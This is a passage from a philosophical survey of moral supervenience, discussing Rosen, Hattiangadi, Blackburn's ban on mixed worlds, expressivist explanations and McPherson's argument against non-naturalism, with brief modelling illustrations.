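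However, the puzzlement may come from how obvious supervenience seems. If someone told you that Paris was in Peru, you would also suspect that they had misunderstood a word, although the location of Paris is not part of anyone's definition. Misunderstanding is the most charitable explanation when someone denies something so obvious, but it is less plausible when the person has arguments, as the critics of supervenience do. Hare's observation fits the conceptual view, but it fits equally well with the view that supervenience is a very obvious truth of some other kind.

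Michael Smith defends the conceptual view differently. Roberts presents his argument as follows. A moral claim cannot be *barely* true. Something must make it true, and the explanation must end in claims about base properties. If an act is wrong, a second act with all the same base properties would then have everything that made the first one wrong.

### Moral laws that might have been different

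Fine and Gideon Rosen accept that something important stays fixed between matching cases, but deny that this is metaphysically necessary. Rosen's argument, in Hattiangadi's simplified version, starts from the view that whatever is metaphysically necessary is necessary because of the essence of something, or what that thing is. For example, atoms of gold must have 79 protons because of what gold is.

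If wrongness supervenes on natural properties with metaphysical necessity, then, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it meets one of a possibly infinite list of natural conditions. On the view that every metaphysical necessity is explained by something's essence, this one must be too. If it is explained by the essence of wrongness, the list amounts to a definition of wrongness in natural terms, and non-naturalists are wrong to think that moral properties are irreducible. If it is explained by the essence of the natural properties, then what it is to be a proton, say, might have to involve goodness or wrongness, which Rosen finds incredible. A non-naturalist who accepts this view of necessity therefore has to give up metaphysical supervenience. A reader who is surer of supervenience than of non-naturalism can reject non-naturalism instead.

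Rosen replaces metaphysical necessity with a weaker kind, normative necessity. A moral principle is *fact-independent* if it is true and would still have been true whatever the non-moral facts had been. For example, pain would still be bad if the dinosaurs had survived. A proposition is *normatively necessary* if it is true in every possible world where all our fact-independent moral principles are true. On Rosen's view, those principles are false in some very remote worlds, and no non-moral difference explains why.

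The surviving thesis is *normative supervenience*: if two worlds have the same basic moral laws and are alike in all natural respects, they are alike in all moral respects. Hattiangadi argues that this is enough for our ordinary judgements, such as that Martin Luther King was a good person and that anyone exactly like him would be good too. When we ask whether such a person would be good, we consider the nearest worlds that contain one, and those worlds have our moral laws. Rosen adds that our judgements about very remote worlds may be unreliable, and that we may be mistaking a normative impossibility for a metaphysical one.

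James Dreier objects that this view makes us morally lucky in an implausible way. A parent's love for a child is good, but in some world exactly like ours apart from its moral laws, the same love is evil or of no moral interest. The parent then seems lucky that this love is good.

*Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* (2023) argues that Rosen's view leads to a deeper problem for robust realists, who believe in mind-independent, non-natural moral facts. According to robust realism, it is a moral fact that persons are especially valuable beings. If the moral laws could have been different, it can look like a coincidence that beings like us are valuable under the actual ones.

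Hattiangadi defends contingent moral laws by comparing them with laws of nature. Many philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different and do not ask for a deeper reason why ours hold. Hattiangadi sees no reason why this should be a problem in ethics if it is acceptable in physics. But Sidgwick's point was that we cannot accept in ethics the arbitrary element we accept in physics. Dreier's example of the parent shows why someone might agree with Sidgwick, and the comparison with physics gives no independent reason to disagree.

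A modeller does not need to settle this. Moving from a simulated pond to a real river changes the depth of the water and perhaps the strength of the current, but such changes do not affect a fact-independent principle. Nobody could build an environment in which Rosen's moral laws fail. Normative supervenience is therefore enough for verdicts to transfer from one environment to another, as long as the state records everything that the principles make relevant.

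### Conceiving of a different morality

Hattiangadi also has an argument of her own, which does not depend on Rosen's view of necessity. It is addressed to non-naturalists and assumes throughout that they are right about moral properties. Let *N* be a complete description of the natural facts, including psychological and social ones. Let *T* be the statement that nothing exists beyond what *N* requires, and let *M* be some moral truth. Supervenience entails

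□ (*N* & *T* → *M*),

so it is false if *N* and *T* could be true without *M*. Hattiangadi argues that this combination is conceivable, and then that it is possible.

In the trolley problem, a driver can save five people only by killing one. If utilitarianism is true and the driver is permitted to do this, a deontologist who thinks the driver must not kill is wrong about *M*. But the deontologist need not have missed any natural fact or misunderstood the word "permitted". So it is conceivable, at least at first sight, that *N* and *T* are true and *M* is false.

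It is harder to conceive that Hitler did everything he actually did and yet did no wrong. Alison Hills suggests that this is because we are unwilling to imagine it. When less is at stake, as with a lie told out of kindness, we can easily conceive of the act being permissible and also of it being wrong. Hattiangadi adds that the argument would succeed even if the horrific cases were impossible, because a single mild case is enough to refute supervenience.

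A defender of the conceptual view might reply that some moral principles are built into the meanings of moral words, so that enough reflection would expose the deontologist's error. Hattiangadi answers with an imaginary community, the Evils, who use words like "pleasure" and "pain" as we do but think whatever is painful is to some extent good. We seem to have a real disagreement with them about what is good. If "pleasure is good" were part of the meaning of "good", they would be using a different concept, and the disagreement would be only apparent.

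That supports the claim that no principle leading from natural facts to moral ones is true by definition. It does not refute the mixed thesis, because that thesis does not specify which base properties guarantee a moral one. To refute it, Hattiangadi has to infer what is possible from what is conceivable, but some conceivable things are impossible. For example, someone ignorant of chemistry can conceive that water is not H₂O, although water could not have been anything else.

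Hattiangadi argues that moral words leave no such gap between what we can conceive and what is possible. "Water" picks out whatever the stuff in our rivers turns out to be, but if non-naturalism is true, "good" plausibly picks out the same non-natural property however the natural world turns out, and in every possible world. Hattiangadi calls such concepts *super-rigid*. When all the concepts in a description are super-rigid, any scenario we can coherently conceive as fitting it corresponds to a possible world.

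The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of plutonium. Someone who has forgotten its atomic number can conceive of several answers, but they do not think that one possible plutonium atom could have 100 protons and another 110. In the same way, we can conceive that utilitarianism is true or that it is false, depending on how the argument in ethics turns out. It is much harder to make sense of two worlds alike in every base respect, with utilitarianism true in only one.

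Hattiangadi could reply that "plutonium", like "water", is not super-rigid, but an unproved conjecture in arithmetic would illustrate the objection just as well. We can conceive of it being true and of it being false, yet nobody concludes that it is true in some worlds and false in others. Hattiangadi acknowledges a worry about unprovable mathematical statements but sets it aside because moral truths do not seem relevantly similar. A non-naturalist may think that basic moral principles are similar, since both would be necessary. Hattiangadi answers that non-naturalists have no good way to support that necessity, because every close tie between the natural and the moral threatens to turn their view into naturalism. Hattiangadi's argument therefore depends heavily on whether non-naturalists can explain why moral laws hold necessarily.

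If the argument succeeds, weak and normative supervenience still hold. Moral laws are universal within a world, so if the law in a world is utilitarian, two acts there that both maximise happiness are both right. If only the part about the Evils succeeds, strong supervenience can still be metaphysically necessary, and its defenders need only give up the claim that particular moral principles are true by definition.

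Contingent moral laws also make moral knowledge harder to understand. If two worlds with the same natural facts can have different moral laws, we cannot observe which of them we are in. Hattiangadi compares our knowledge of moral laws to our knowledge of what would happen in imaginary situations, which we work out from background beliefs without making new observations. This reasonably describes how people apply the moral beliefs they have, but it is less clear how it would help someone whose background beliefs fit the moral laws of a different world.

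### Courage, cruelty and other thick concepts

Jonathan Dancy and Roberts question supervenience on different grounds. *Thin* ethical concepts, such as "right", "good" and "ought", evaluate a thing without describing it in much detail. *Thick* concepts, such as "courageous", "kind" and "cruel", seem to both evaluate and describe. Monty Python's Sir Robin runs away from battle. Perhaps he ought to have run, but we could not call him courageous for it.

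Thick properties often explain thin ones, as when an act is wrong because it is cruel. Smith's argument requires such explanations to continue until they reach base properties. Roberts tries to trace one that far. The act was cruel because it was the gratuitous harming of an innocent person. It was gratuitous because it was unjustified, it was a harm because it involved a malicious deceit, and the person was innocent because they had done nothing wrong. Each step introduces further evaluative terms, and nothing in our concepts guarantees that the explanation will end in purely non-evaluative terms.

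Roberts calls this view of thick concepts *irreducible thickness* and combines it with *radical holism*, the view that acts sharing a moral property need have no base properties in common. Neither view entails that supervenience fails. But Roberts claims that both are conceptually possible, and that a non-naturalist who accepts them can reject the mixed thesis without conceptual confusion.

The combination also affects arguments from what we can conceive. When we imagine a second genocide just like an actual one, we are supposed to copy only its base properties. Roberts suspects that we copy the cruelty and the malice as well. If so, the copy would always be an atrocity, and the exercise would not show that the base properties were enough to make it one.

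The usual reply is that thick properties are, if anything, the most convincing examples of supervenience. Suppose two worlds are alike in every base respect, including what Doris does, her fears, beliefs and intentions, and the danger she faces. It is very hard to believe that she is brave in only one of them. Roberts could ask whether "danger" is already evaluative, since danger is a risk of something bad. But we can instead describe the fire, the distance to the door and the chance of burns, and it is still hard to see how Doris could be brave in only one world.

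Roberts's argument about what we can state is stronger. Even if the base always settles whether an act is cruel, there may be no way to write down how without using evaluative words. Supervenience does not require that anyone can, since the function may be no more than van Benthem's look-up table. Roberts replies that if we cannot formulate the connection, it is hard to see what neutral reason we have for thinking it exists. The reason would have to come from cases like Doris's, which support supervenience better as a substantive claim than as a truth about the meanings of words.

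Even if Roberts is right about everything, a weaker thesis still holds: two acts cannot differ in thin respects if they are alike in all others, including thick ones. Dancy similarly holds that where exactly the same reasons are present, we must make the same moral judgement, whether or not anyone can describe those reasons in base terms.

A modeller can build this weaker thesis into the bridge world by adding a variable for whether the agent's last act was cruel. The label "the agent acted wrongly" may then be a function of the enlarged state, and an agent could use the same function on different bridges. But the new variable still needs a value on each bridge. If thick concepts such as cruelty are irreducible, a programmer may have no rule for working out that value from people's positions and survival times, and would need somebody who can recognise cruelty.

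## Whether supervenience counts against moral realism

People often say that an act was wrong because it was cruel. In 1977 J. L. Mackie asked what relation between the cruelty and the wrongness this "because" stands for, and how we come to know that the relation holds for a particular act. He denied that the relation was conceptual entailment, so understanding the words "cruel" and "wrong" would not be enough to answer either question. His targets were *moral realists*, who think that there are moral facts and that moral claims are attempts to describe them.

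The same questions are easy to answer about the law. A driver's speed was illegal because it was over the limit, which a legislature set and anyone can look up. But realists do not think that anybody made cruelty wrong by enacting a rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Nick Zangwill's answer to the question about knowledge. Anyone who judges an act to be wrong is committed to its being wrong because of some other property. Zangwill infers that we can know which acts are wrong only by knowing their base properties and the principles that link these properties to wrongness. He argues that we know the principles *a priori*, without relying on observation. But we also say that a chess move wins, or that a speed is illegal, because of some other fact, and we learn the rules of chess and the law by observation. So the fact that we judge acts to be wrong because of other properties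 does not by itself show where moral knowledge comes from.

Realists should have some answer to both questions. Mackie did not show that they can't, and Simon Blackburn developed supervenience into a fuller argument against them.

### The ban on mixed worlds

Blackburn published versions of the argument in 1971, 1984 and 1985. It has two premises:

1. It is conceptually necessary that if two things are alike in every natural respect, they are alike in every moral respect.
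2. No natural description of a thing, however complete, conceptually entails a moral description of it.

*Blackburn’s Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism* (Noonan, 2020) says that Blackburn uses "natural" broadly enough to include the supernatural, so a natural description may mention that Odin commanded the act. The base must still leave out some facts about which individual a thing is, as in the case of Brenda and Sam. Blackburn assumed some such limit in 1985 but didn't specify it.

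Suppose an act of promise-breaking maximises happiness, and let *s* be its complete natural description. Utilitarians say the act is right, and some of their opponents say it is wrong. By the second premise, neither side is misusing words, so we can conceive of a world in which acts that fit *s* are wrong and another in which they are not. But by the first premise, we cannot conceive of a world that contains two acts that fit *s*, only one of which is wrong. Blackburn calls this a ban on "mixed worlds".

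We can restate this with labels. Let *W* be the label "this act is wrong". We can conceive of a labelling with *L*(*s*) = {*W*} and of another with *L*(*s*) = ∅, but not of an assignment that gives *s* both label sets at once. If ten acts fit *s* and wrongness could be distributed freely among them, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible distributions. The ban leaves two, in which all ten acts are wrong or none is.

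The realist thinks that "wrong" picks out a property, and conceptually separate properties usually combine freely. Having red hair does not entail being left-handed, so among ten redheads any number may be left-handed. Similarly, if an act's natural features leave open whether it is wrong, it seems that one act could be wrong and another with the same natural features not wrong. In a passage that Noonan quotes, Blackburn compares the realist's position to one in which people of two kinds exist but "there is a ban on them travelling to the same place". Blackburn thinks anti-realists can explain the ban by what moral judgements are for, while realists have to accept it as a mystery.

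### How realists have replied

Some realists reject the first premise. Roberts denies that anyone has shown supervenience to be a conceptual truth, and a realist who agrees has no conceptual ban to explain. This reply defeats Blackburn's argument, but a realist who still thinks that moral facts supervene with metaphysical necessity has to explain that necessity. Many realists also find the first premise obvious, and they would have to give it up to make this reply.

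Frank Jackson rejects the second premise because he thinks we can analyse rightness in descriptive terms. A complete description of the promise-breaking would then entail a verdict on it, and one of the two labellings would be incoherent, though perhaps not obviously so. James Dreier suggests that Blackburn begs the question against realists of this sort. These realists still have to answer G. E. Moore's *open question argument*. However we describe a thing in natural terms, it seems that a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. A correct analysis may be hard to recognise, so the question could seem open when it isn't.

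Sydney Shoemaker accuses Blackburn of "trying to explain a non-fact". The ban on worlds where some acts fitting *s* are wrong and others are not is puzzling only if there are possible worlds where all such acts are wrong and others where none are. On strong supervenience, only one of these two kinds of world is possible, even if we can conceive of both. Dreier supports this with Hare's example of St Francis, since anyone exactly like him would seem to be good in any other possible world too. If that is right, there is no puzzle about why the two kinds of world can't be mixed.

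Noonan points out that this reply works only against Blackburn's later versions, because the 1971 version concerns what we can know a priori and does not mention possible worlds. We can know a priori that two naturally identical acts are morally identical, but we cannot know a priori, for any natural description, that an act which fits it is wrong. That combination needs explaining even if moral laws are the same in every possible world. Noonan seems right, so the reply changes the question from what is possible to what our concepts allow us to know.

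Noonan then offers realists an explanation that uses an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. In the example, "Julius" names whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson, but nobody could work that out from the meaning of "Julius". Suppose two people have exactly the same acquaintances, and we have a list of those acquaintances by their ordinary names. The list does not conceptually entail that either person knows Julius, even if Judson is on it. Yet we can be certain, without any research, that both people know Julius or neither does.

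This has the same structure as Blackburn's two premises, and it isn't mysterious. "Julius" names somebody who, if he is an acquaintance at all, is already on the list under another name. A realist can say that "wrongness" similarly names a natural property through a description. Suppose, for example, that it named whichever natural property arouses disapproval in impartial people. We would have to find out which property that was, but we would know in advance that two acts with the same natural properties either both had it or both lacked it.

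Dreier makes the same point more generally. If it is a conceptual truth that moral properties are natural properties, then we should expect both premises. This is a good answer for naturalists, but non-naturalists can't use it, because they hold that wrongness is not identical to any natural property. Some naturalists may hesitate too, since if naturalism were a conceptual truth, Moore's non-naturalism would conflict with the concept of goodness, and Moore does not seem to have been confused about that concept.

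Russ Shafer-Landau argues that our concepts give us only limited insight into reality, so it is no surprise that we can tell from them that natural features fix moral ones, but not how. Non-naturalists can use this reply. It explains why competent speakers can disagree about the promise-breaking. It is less clear that it explains how they can all be sure that there is a single correct labelling, which is the part Blackburn found mysterious. In *Supervenience and moral realism* (1994), Shafer-Landau gives three responses to Blackburn, one of which is to reject the demand for an explanation.

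Jonas Olson also questions the demand. The two premises are consistent, so people could choose to introduce a concept that satisfies both, and perhaps our moral concepts are like that. Blackburn would answer that we then need to know why people chose such a concept. *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism* (Atiq 2020) describes a further difficulty for a non-naturalist who calls the choice arbitrary. If moral properties really supervene, it would be a remarkable coincidence for an arbitrary convention about words to match how those properties are distributed.

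Blackburn's argument therefore has little force against a naturalist who accepts Jackson's or Noonan's account of moral words, but more against a non-naturalist who thinks that supervenience is a conceptual truth. Even then, it favours anti-realism only if anti-realists can explain the ban on mixed worlds better.

### Supervenience as a rule for judgements

Some anti-realists have to explain supervenience too, because it covers merely possible acts as well as actual ones. If Mackie was right that nothing has any moral properties, no two actual acts differ morally. But someone who thinks that acts merely happen not to be wrong has to allow that some possible acts are wrong, and then has to explain why their wrongness supervenes. If supervenience is a conceptual truth, anti-realists avoid having to explain it only if wrong acts are conceptually impossible, like married bachelors. Metaphysical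 impossibility is not enough, and few people would say that wrong acts are conceptually impossible.

Other anti-realists understand the thesis differently. In 1988 James Klagge distinguished *ontological* supervenience, which relates properties, from *ascriptive* supervenience, which concerns the people who make moral judgements. The ascriptive thesis is that anyone who believes two cases to be alike in every base respect, and still treats them as morally different, makes a mistake. Suppose someone condemns one embezzlement, excuses another, and insists that the two were alike in all other ways. There are at least four kinds of mistake that we could accuse them of:

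- an *alethic* mistake, meaning that at least one of their judgements is false
- an *epistemic* mistake, meaning that at least one of the judgements is unjustified
- a *conceptual* mistake, meaning that the judgements are inconsistent with the meanings of moral words
- an *ethical* mistake, meaning that it is vicious or objectionable to judge in this way, as it is when a teacher has favourites

One pair of judgements can involve several of these. The alethic version follows from ontological supervenience, though the false judgement need not be a moral one. If the second embezzler was acting under threat, both moral judgements may be true, and the mistake is believing that the cases were alike.

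Most philosophers who defend the ascriptive thesis think that violating it is a conceptual mistake. They need not believe in moral properties, since a rule about how to make moral judgements can apply even if those judgements don't describe anything. Realists can accept the rule too, so it gives realists and anti-realists a common starting point.

### Teaching, deciding and planning

*Expressivists* think that moral claims primarily express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. On their view, someone who says that cruelty is wrong expresses something like disapproval of it. Expressivists have usually claimed that this makes ascriptive supervenience easy to explain. Hare, who thought that moral claims prescribe conduct, gave a similar early explanation.

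Hare thought that much of the point of moral talk is to teach other people our standards. A learner has to see a pattern in what the teacher praises and condemns, and there would be no pattern if the teacher praised one act and condemned another exactly like it. Hare added that censuring someone would be pointless unless that person, or somebody else, might face a similar choice again.

In Blackburn's explanation of supervenience, we moralise to choose, rank, approve and forbid things on the basis of their natural properties, and we want others to share our attitudes so that we can coordinate. If we favoured one act and opposed another with exactly the same natural properties, our attitudes would give no guidance to somebody considering a third such act.

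Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon have criticised these explanations. Consistency may be useful, but that does not make it a conceptual requirement. Legibility is useful in a road sign, for example, but an illegible road sign is not a contradiction in terms. Also, teachers and decision-makers need consistent attitudes only towards situations they might face, or similar ones, whereas supervenience covers every possible world, however remote.

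In *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, Franzén raises the related objection that Hare and Blackburn tried to explain only weak supervenience, so their explanations are outdated if the strong thesis is correct. Franzén keeps the anti-realist approach and offers a new explanation of strong supervenience.

Allan Gibbard's account avoids some of these problems because plans can cover any situation, including those we will never be in. On his view, to judge that one ought to do something in a situation is to plan to do it there. In principle, a planner could have a universal plan with an instruction for every possible situation. Gibbard argues that a plan can distinguish situations only by their "prosaically factual" properties, which are roughly those that an empirical science could recognise. If you try to plan to help in one situation but not in another, and cannot name such a difference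 between them, you have no plan. Nobody can make the corresponding moral judgement either, because there is no state of mind for it to express.

Matthew Chrisman and Sturgeon ask why planners must be consistent on such a large scale. People often have conflicting aims. At noon I may want to go out for dinner, and at three I may want to stay in. Sturgeon asks why noticing this conflict should be a cause for alarm and not "just for amusement". Atiq points out that this is not quite a counterexample to Gibbard, because it involves two separate states of mind and Gibbard excludes only a single plan with both parts. But the question still matters for the ascriptive thesis, because people who treat like cases differently will often have formed the two judgements on different occasions.

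An expressivist could add that we disapprove of inconsistent moral attitudes. *Expressivism, Constructivism, and the Supervenience of Moral Properties* (2012) includes the objection that this disapproval is just another attitude people happen to have. If they might have lacked it, it cannot explain why supervenience holds necessarily.

### Favouring Fred because he is Fred

Atiq, an expressivist, thinks that these explanations have a deeper problem, which comes from the restriction to repeatable properties. Suppose Fred and Bob are exactly alike in every respect that different people can share. The supervenience thesis that interests philosophers implies that they are morally alike. But somebody can want to help Fred and not Bob simply because Fred is Fred, though the desire may be whimsical or unfair. If a moral judgement is nothing more than a motivation of this kind, then "we ought to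 help Fred but not Bob" is an intelligible moral judgement, and supervenience is not a conceptual truth.

If the base included people's identities, expressivists could easily explain supervenience. Two situations alike in the base would be the same situation, and a single desire can't aim at both helping and not helping in the same situation. But that version of supervenience is trivial, and realists can explain it just as easily.

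Gibbard's plans seem to offer a way out, since a planner who cannot tell Fred from Bob cannot plan to treat them differently. Atiq considers the best case for this, which is that plans resemble intentions. You can intend to do something only if you think you have a reasonable chance of doing it. If you could never tell which man was in front of you, you could wish to help only Fred, but you could not intend to.

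This restriction excludes too much. Suppose Joe would cure cancer by flicking a light switch on and off, but has no way of knowing this. The claim that he ought to flick the switch makes sense, whether or not it is true. Nobody in Joe's position could intend to flick the switch as a cure for cancer, so the claim cannot express such an intention. An expressivist might say that it expresses what an all-knowing adviser would intend in Joe's place. But such an adviser would also know which man was Fred, and could intend to help only him.

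The expressivist could stipulate that a motivation counts as moral only if it ignores identities. Atiq finds this arbitrary, because such motivations are not otherwise a natural kind. Realists could make a similar stipulation about moral concepts, so expressivists would lose the advantage that Blackburn claimed for them. Coordination doesn't require the restriction either, since people who all wanted to favour Fred could coordinate.

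Christine Tiefensee might disagree about that last point. She is an *inferentialist*, meaning that she explains the meaning of words by their role in reasoning. She holds that the main function of moral words is to systematise steps from thought to action, such as "they are hurt, so I shall help them", by marking the steps we take to be universally legitimate. If she is right, moral words are not for steps like "he is Fred, so I shall help him". Atiq would presumably want evidence for the claim of universality that did not come from supervenience itself.

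Atiq proposes that supervenience is an ordinary moral truth. Asserting it expresses a desire not to treat people differently merely because of who they are, and the reasons for having this desire are moral, such as the equality of persons. Supervenience seems like a conceptual truth because we find it hard to imagine having the opposite desire. Similarly, we can hardly make sense of someone who thinks that genocide is permissible, even though that person may not have misunderstood any words.

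The part about imagination is doubtful. Atiq calls desires that depend on identity highly unusual, but love may be a common example. A mother would not agree to exchange her son for an exact duplicate. If we can easily understand her attachment, our difficulty in making sense of a moral judgement that favours Fred must have some other source. Her attachment does support Atiq's main point that motivation in general need not ignore identities.

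### From judgements to properties

Many expressivists now say much of what realists say. Blackburn's *quasi-realism* starts from attitudes and tries to justify talk of moral truths, facts and properties. On this view, to say it is a fact that we ought to help the poor is only to say that we ought to help the poor, and both sentences express the same attitude.

A quasi-realist who accepts talk of moral properties also seems committed to ontological supervenience. Dreier argues in *Explaining the Quasi-Real* (2015) that quasi-realists have not explained this. Hare, Blackburn and Gibbard tried to explain why people must *judge* like cases alike. But explaining why people must judge something to be so is different from explaining why it is so. A psychologist might discover why everyone who can count believes that seven is prime without explaining why seven is prime.

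In later work, Vilma Venesmaa argues that expressivism can explain why supervenience seems obvious to us. We see it as a pattern that all moral properties have to fit, without testing them one by one. A definition of "wrong" in natural terms would make wrongness supervene, but it would not explain why the general pattern is so easy to see. Expressivism may well have an advantage in explaining our knowledge of supervenience, but this does not meet Dreier's challenge, which is about the properties. Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett have since developed that challenge further, against what they call *conciliatory expressivism*.

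Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, separates conciliatory expressivism, which is a metaethical project, from quasi-realism proper, which is a view within ethics. The distinction suggests a way for an expressivist to answer Dreier. If talk of moral properties is just more moral talk, then "why do moral properties supervene?" is a moral question and should have a moral answer. Atiq gives an answer of this kind by appealing to the equality of persons. But a realist can make the same appeal, so it gives the expressivist no advantage.

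Any such answer must also explain "because", which Mackie's first question was about. Quasi-realists want to say that we disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong, and to deny that it is wrong because we disapprove. Berker (2020) argues in *Quasi-Dependence* that their standard explanation of what such denials mean confuses dependence with covariation. Roughly, quasi-realists take the denial to mean that kicking dogs would still be wrong if we approved of it, which is a claim only about covariation. Berker proposes a different account of what expressivists do when they make claims about dependence.

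*If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing* recommends that expressivists avoid such metaphysical relations. On this proposal, we normally explain why something is wrong by showing that a particular moral injunction follows from a more general one. For example, "do not kick dogs" might follow from "do not be cruel", and then kicking dogs is wrong because it is cruel. This gives Mackie's "because" a meaning without any special relation between properties. It would also let an expressivist derive "treat like cases alike" from "treat people as equals". However, the most general injunction could not be explained this way.

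## How moral realists explain supervenience

An expressivist can treat "wrong because it is cruel" as a step from one injunction to another. Moral realists think that wrongness is a property acts really have, so they need to explain why it can't vary while an act's other features stay the same. This is easy if wrongness is itself a natural property. Non-naturalists deny that it is, and McPherson argues that supervenience therefore counts against their view. Unlike Blackburn's argument, McPherson's does not depend on supervenience being a conceptual truth.

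### The cost of a brute connection

The argument has three premises:

1. No two possible worlds are alike in all base respects but different in ethical respects.
2. Non-naturalists have to treat this as a brute necessary connection between discontinuous properties.
3. A commitment to brute necessary connections between discontinuous properties counts significantly against a view.

A connection is *brute* if it needs an explanation but has none. Two properties are *discontinuous* if they are not identical, neither reduces to the other, and they belong to fundamentally different kinds. The third condition matters because some realists reject reduction but are still naturalists. Richard Boyd, for example, suggested that goodness is a cluster of properties that natural processes tend to keep together. No single property would be identical to goodness, but we could describe goodness in terms of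 causes and feedback, so it would be continuous with the rest of nature.

Many non-naturalists insist that normative and natural facts are discontinuous. David Enoch thinks they are "just too different", and Derek Parfit compared them to rivers and sonnets, which we can tell apart without investigation.

The third premise is a weaker version of *Hume's dictum*, the claim that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If the dictum is true, moral properties that are distinct from base properties cannot supervene on them with metaphysical necessity. An obvious problem for the dictum is that a scarlet surface has to be red, although being scarlet and being red are different properties. A crimson surface, for example, is red but not scarlet. A defender can reply that scarlet and red are not distinct in the relevant sense, but then has to say what that sense is. If "distinct"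 only means "not necessarily connected", the dictum is trivial.

McPherson's premise avoids the problem in two ways. Red and scarlet are continuous, because any theory of colour will give the same general account of both. On one view, their connection also has an explanation, because being red consists in having any one of a range of shades that includes scarlet. The premise only identifies something that counts against a view, so the other merits of non-naturalism could outweigh this objection.

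A brute connection counts against a theory because it is an unexplained exception to a natural starting assumption about properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the assumption that, for any two properties, a thing can have both, either one alone, or neither. Being red and being square fit this assumption. Being scarlet and being red don't, since nothing can be scarlet without being red, but what it is to be red explains why. It is also impossible for an act to have all the base features of the embezzlement without being wrong. If wrongness is entirely different in kind from those features, it is hard to see what makes this impossible.

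### From supervenience to identity

Frank Jackson and Campbell Brown think that supervenience itself shows moral properties to be base properties. A small example illustrates the first step of their argument. Suppose that acts have only three base features: whether they deceive somebody (*d*), whether they hurt somebody (*h*), and whether the people affected have consented (*c*). Suppose also that deceiving or hurting people is wrong unless they have consented, as a magician's audience and a boxer have. There are eight complete descriptions of an act:

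| Deceives | Hurts | Consent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | not wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | not wrong |
| yes | no | no | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | not wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong |
| no | no | yes | not wrong |
| no | no | no | not wrong |

Now join the three descriptions labelled "wrong" with "or":

(*d* & *h* & ¬*c*) ∨ (*d* & ¬*h* & ¬*c*) ∨ (¬*d* & *h* & ¬*c*).

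Every wrong act meets this condition and no other act does, and it contains no moral words. Here the condition simplifies to (*d* ∨ *h*) & ¬*c*. People with different moral views would label the rows differently, but the method would still work. Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings, 255 label at least one description "wrong", and each of these gives a condition of the same form.

The method depends on supervenience. Suppose two acts each deceived someone without consent but hurt no one, and only one of them was wrong. If we put their shared description in the list, the condition would cover an act that wasn't wrong, and if we left it out, the condition would miss one that was.

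Real acts have far more than three features, and the list of complete descriptions may be infinite. The argument therefore assumes that an infinite disjunction of base properties is itself a base property. On that assumption, every moral property has a base property that is *necessarily coextensive* with it, which means that the two apply to exactly the same things in every possible world. (Whether such a long disjunction deserves to be called a moral principle is another matter.)

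The second step is that necessarily coextensive properties are identical. Brown argues that we should believe in a property only if it can help explain something, and that it can do this only by distinguishing one possibility from another. Wrongness and the long disjunction divide up the possibilities in the same way, so if Brown is right, a separate property of wrongness would explain nothing further.

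Critics have mostly attacked this step. A figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Any possible closed figure with straight sides that has one of these properties also has the other, but the properties seem different, since one concerns angles and the other concerns sides. The step also seems to settle some disputes too easily. A theist who thinks that God necessarily commands exactly those acts that maximise happiness can still wonder whether acts are right because God commands them or because they maximise happiness. But if necessarily coextensive properties are identical, being commanded by God and maximising happiness are the same property, so the theist has no question to settle.

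A more general objection is that facts about what is possible may not be the most basic facts about a thing's nature. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence*, give the example of being pink. Necessarily, if anything is pink, 2 + 2 = 4. It would be absurd to conclude that arithmetic is part of what it is to be pink. So two properties could have different natures even if it is impossible to have one without the other.

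These objections seem strong enough to defeat the argument, but they do little to help the non-naturalist answer McPherson's. Angles and sides are both geometrical, so the triangle example involves no necessary connection between discontinuous properties.

Reductionists also have arguments that do not rely on coextension. Ralf Bader argues that the best explanation of supervenience is a relation between base and moral facts strong enough to make the properties identical. Others define reduction in terms of essence. On a definition close to one of Rosen's, moral properties reduce to base properties if it follows from what each moral property is that certain base conditions are necessary and sufficient for it. Similarly, someone might reduce the number one by saying that to be the number one is just to be the successor of zero.

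Any successful reduction would explain supervenience. If being wrong just is causing needless suffering, for example, two acts cannot differ in wrongness without differing in the needless suffering they cause. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object that the reductionist still has to explain why "wrong" refers to that property rather than another. Reductionists do need a theory of reference, but the question of what "wrong" refers to is about a word, and it would arise even if nobody had thought of supervenience.

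Russ Shafer-Landau claims that an identity between a moral and a natural property needs explaining as much as the necessary connection that non-naturalists posit between such properties does. McPherson replies that it is hard even to hear "Why is X identical to X?" as a real question. We can ask for evidence that wrongness and causing needless suffering are the same property. But once we accept that they are, there is no second property whose connection to the first needs explaining.

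### Properties defined by what they do

Shafer-Landau and Ralph Wedgwood compare their non-naturalism to a view in the philosophy of mind on which mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them. This is usually explained by *functionalism*, which defines a property by what it does. McPherson's example is a Coke machine. Anything that takes money and reliably gives out a Coke is a Coke machine, whether it is made of steel, plastic or mud brick, so being a Coke machine is not identical to having any particular arrangement of matter. But an object's physical arrangement, together with the laws of physics, determines whether it reliably gives out a Coke for money, and therefore whether it is a Coke machine.

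A realist who thinks that goodness is a causal role can explain supervenience in the same way, without leaving any brute facts. A non-naturalist can't, because non-naturalists think that goodness is "just too different" from physical things, whereas a causal role is continuous with the physical things that play it. A Coke machine, for example, is defined by what it does, but it is still a physical thing made of steel and plastic.

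A non-naturalist might replace the causal role with a normative one, and say that to be a reason is to have a certain justifying role *R* and to be realised by base property *B*. Reasons would then be connected with *B* by definition. But McPherson contrasts this with the definition of a bachelor as an adult, unmarried man. The parts of that definition can combine with other things, as in married men and unmarried women, whereas *R* can combine only with *B*. Nothing in the definition explains why, for instance, the promotion of suffering couldn't have the role *R* instead. The explanation of one necessary connection therefore relies on another that is just as puzzling, which McPherson calls *bruteness revenge*.

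### Grounding

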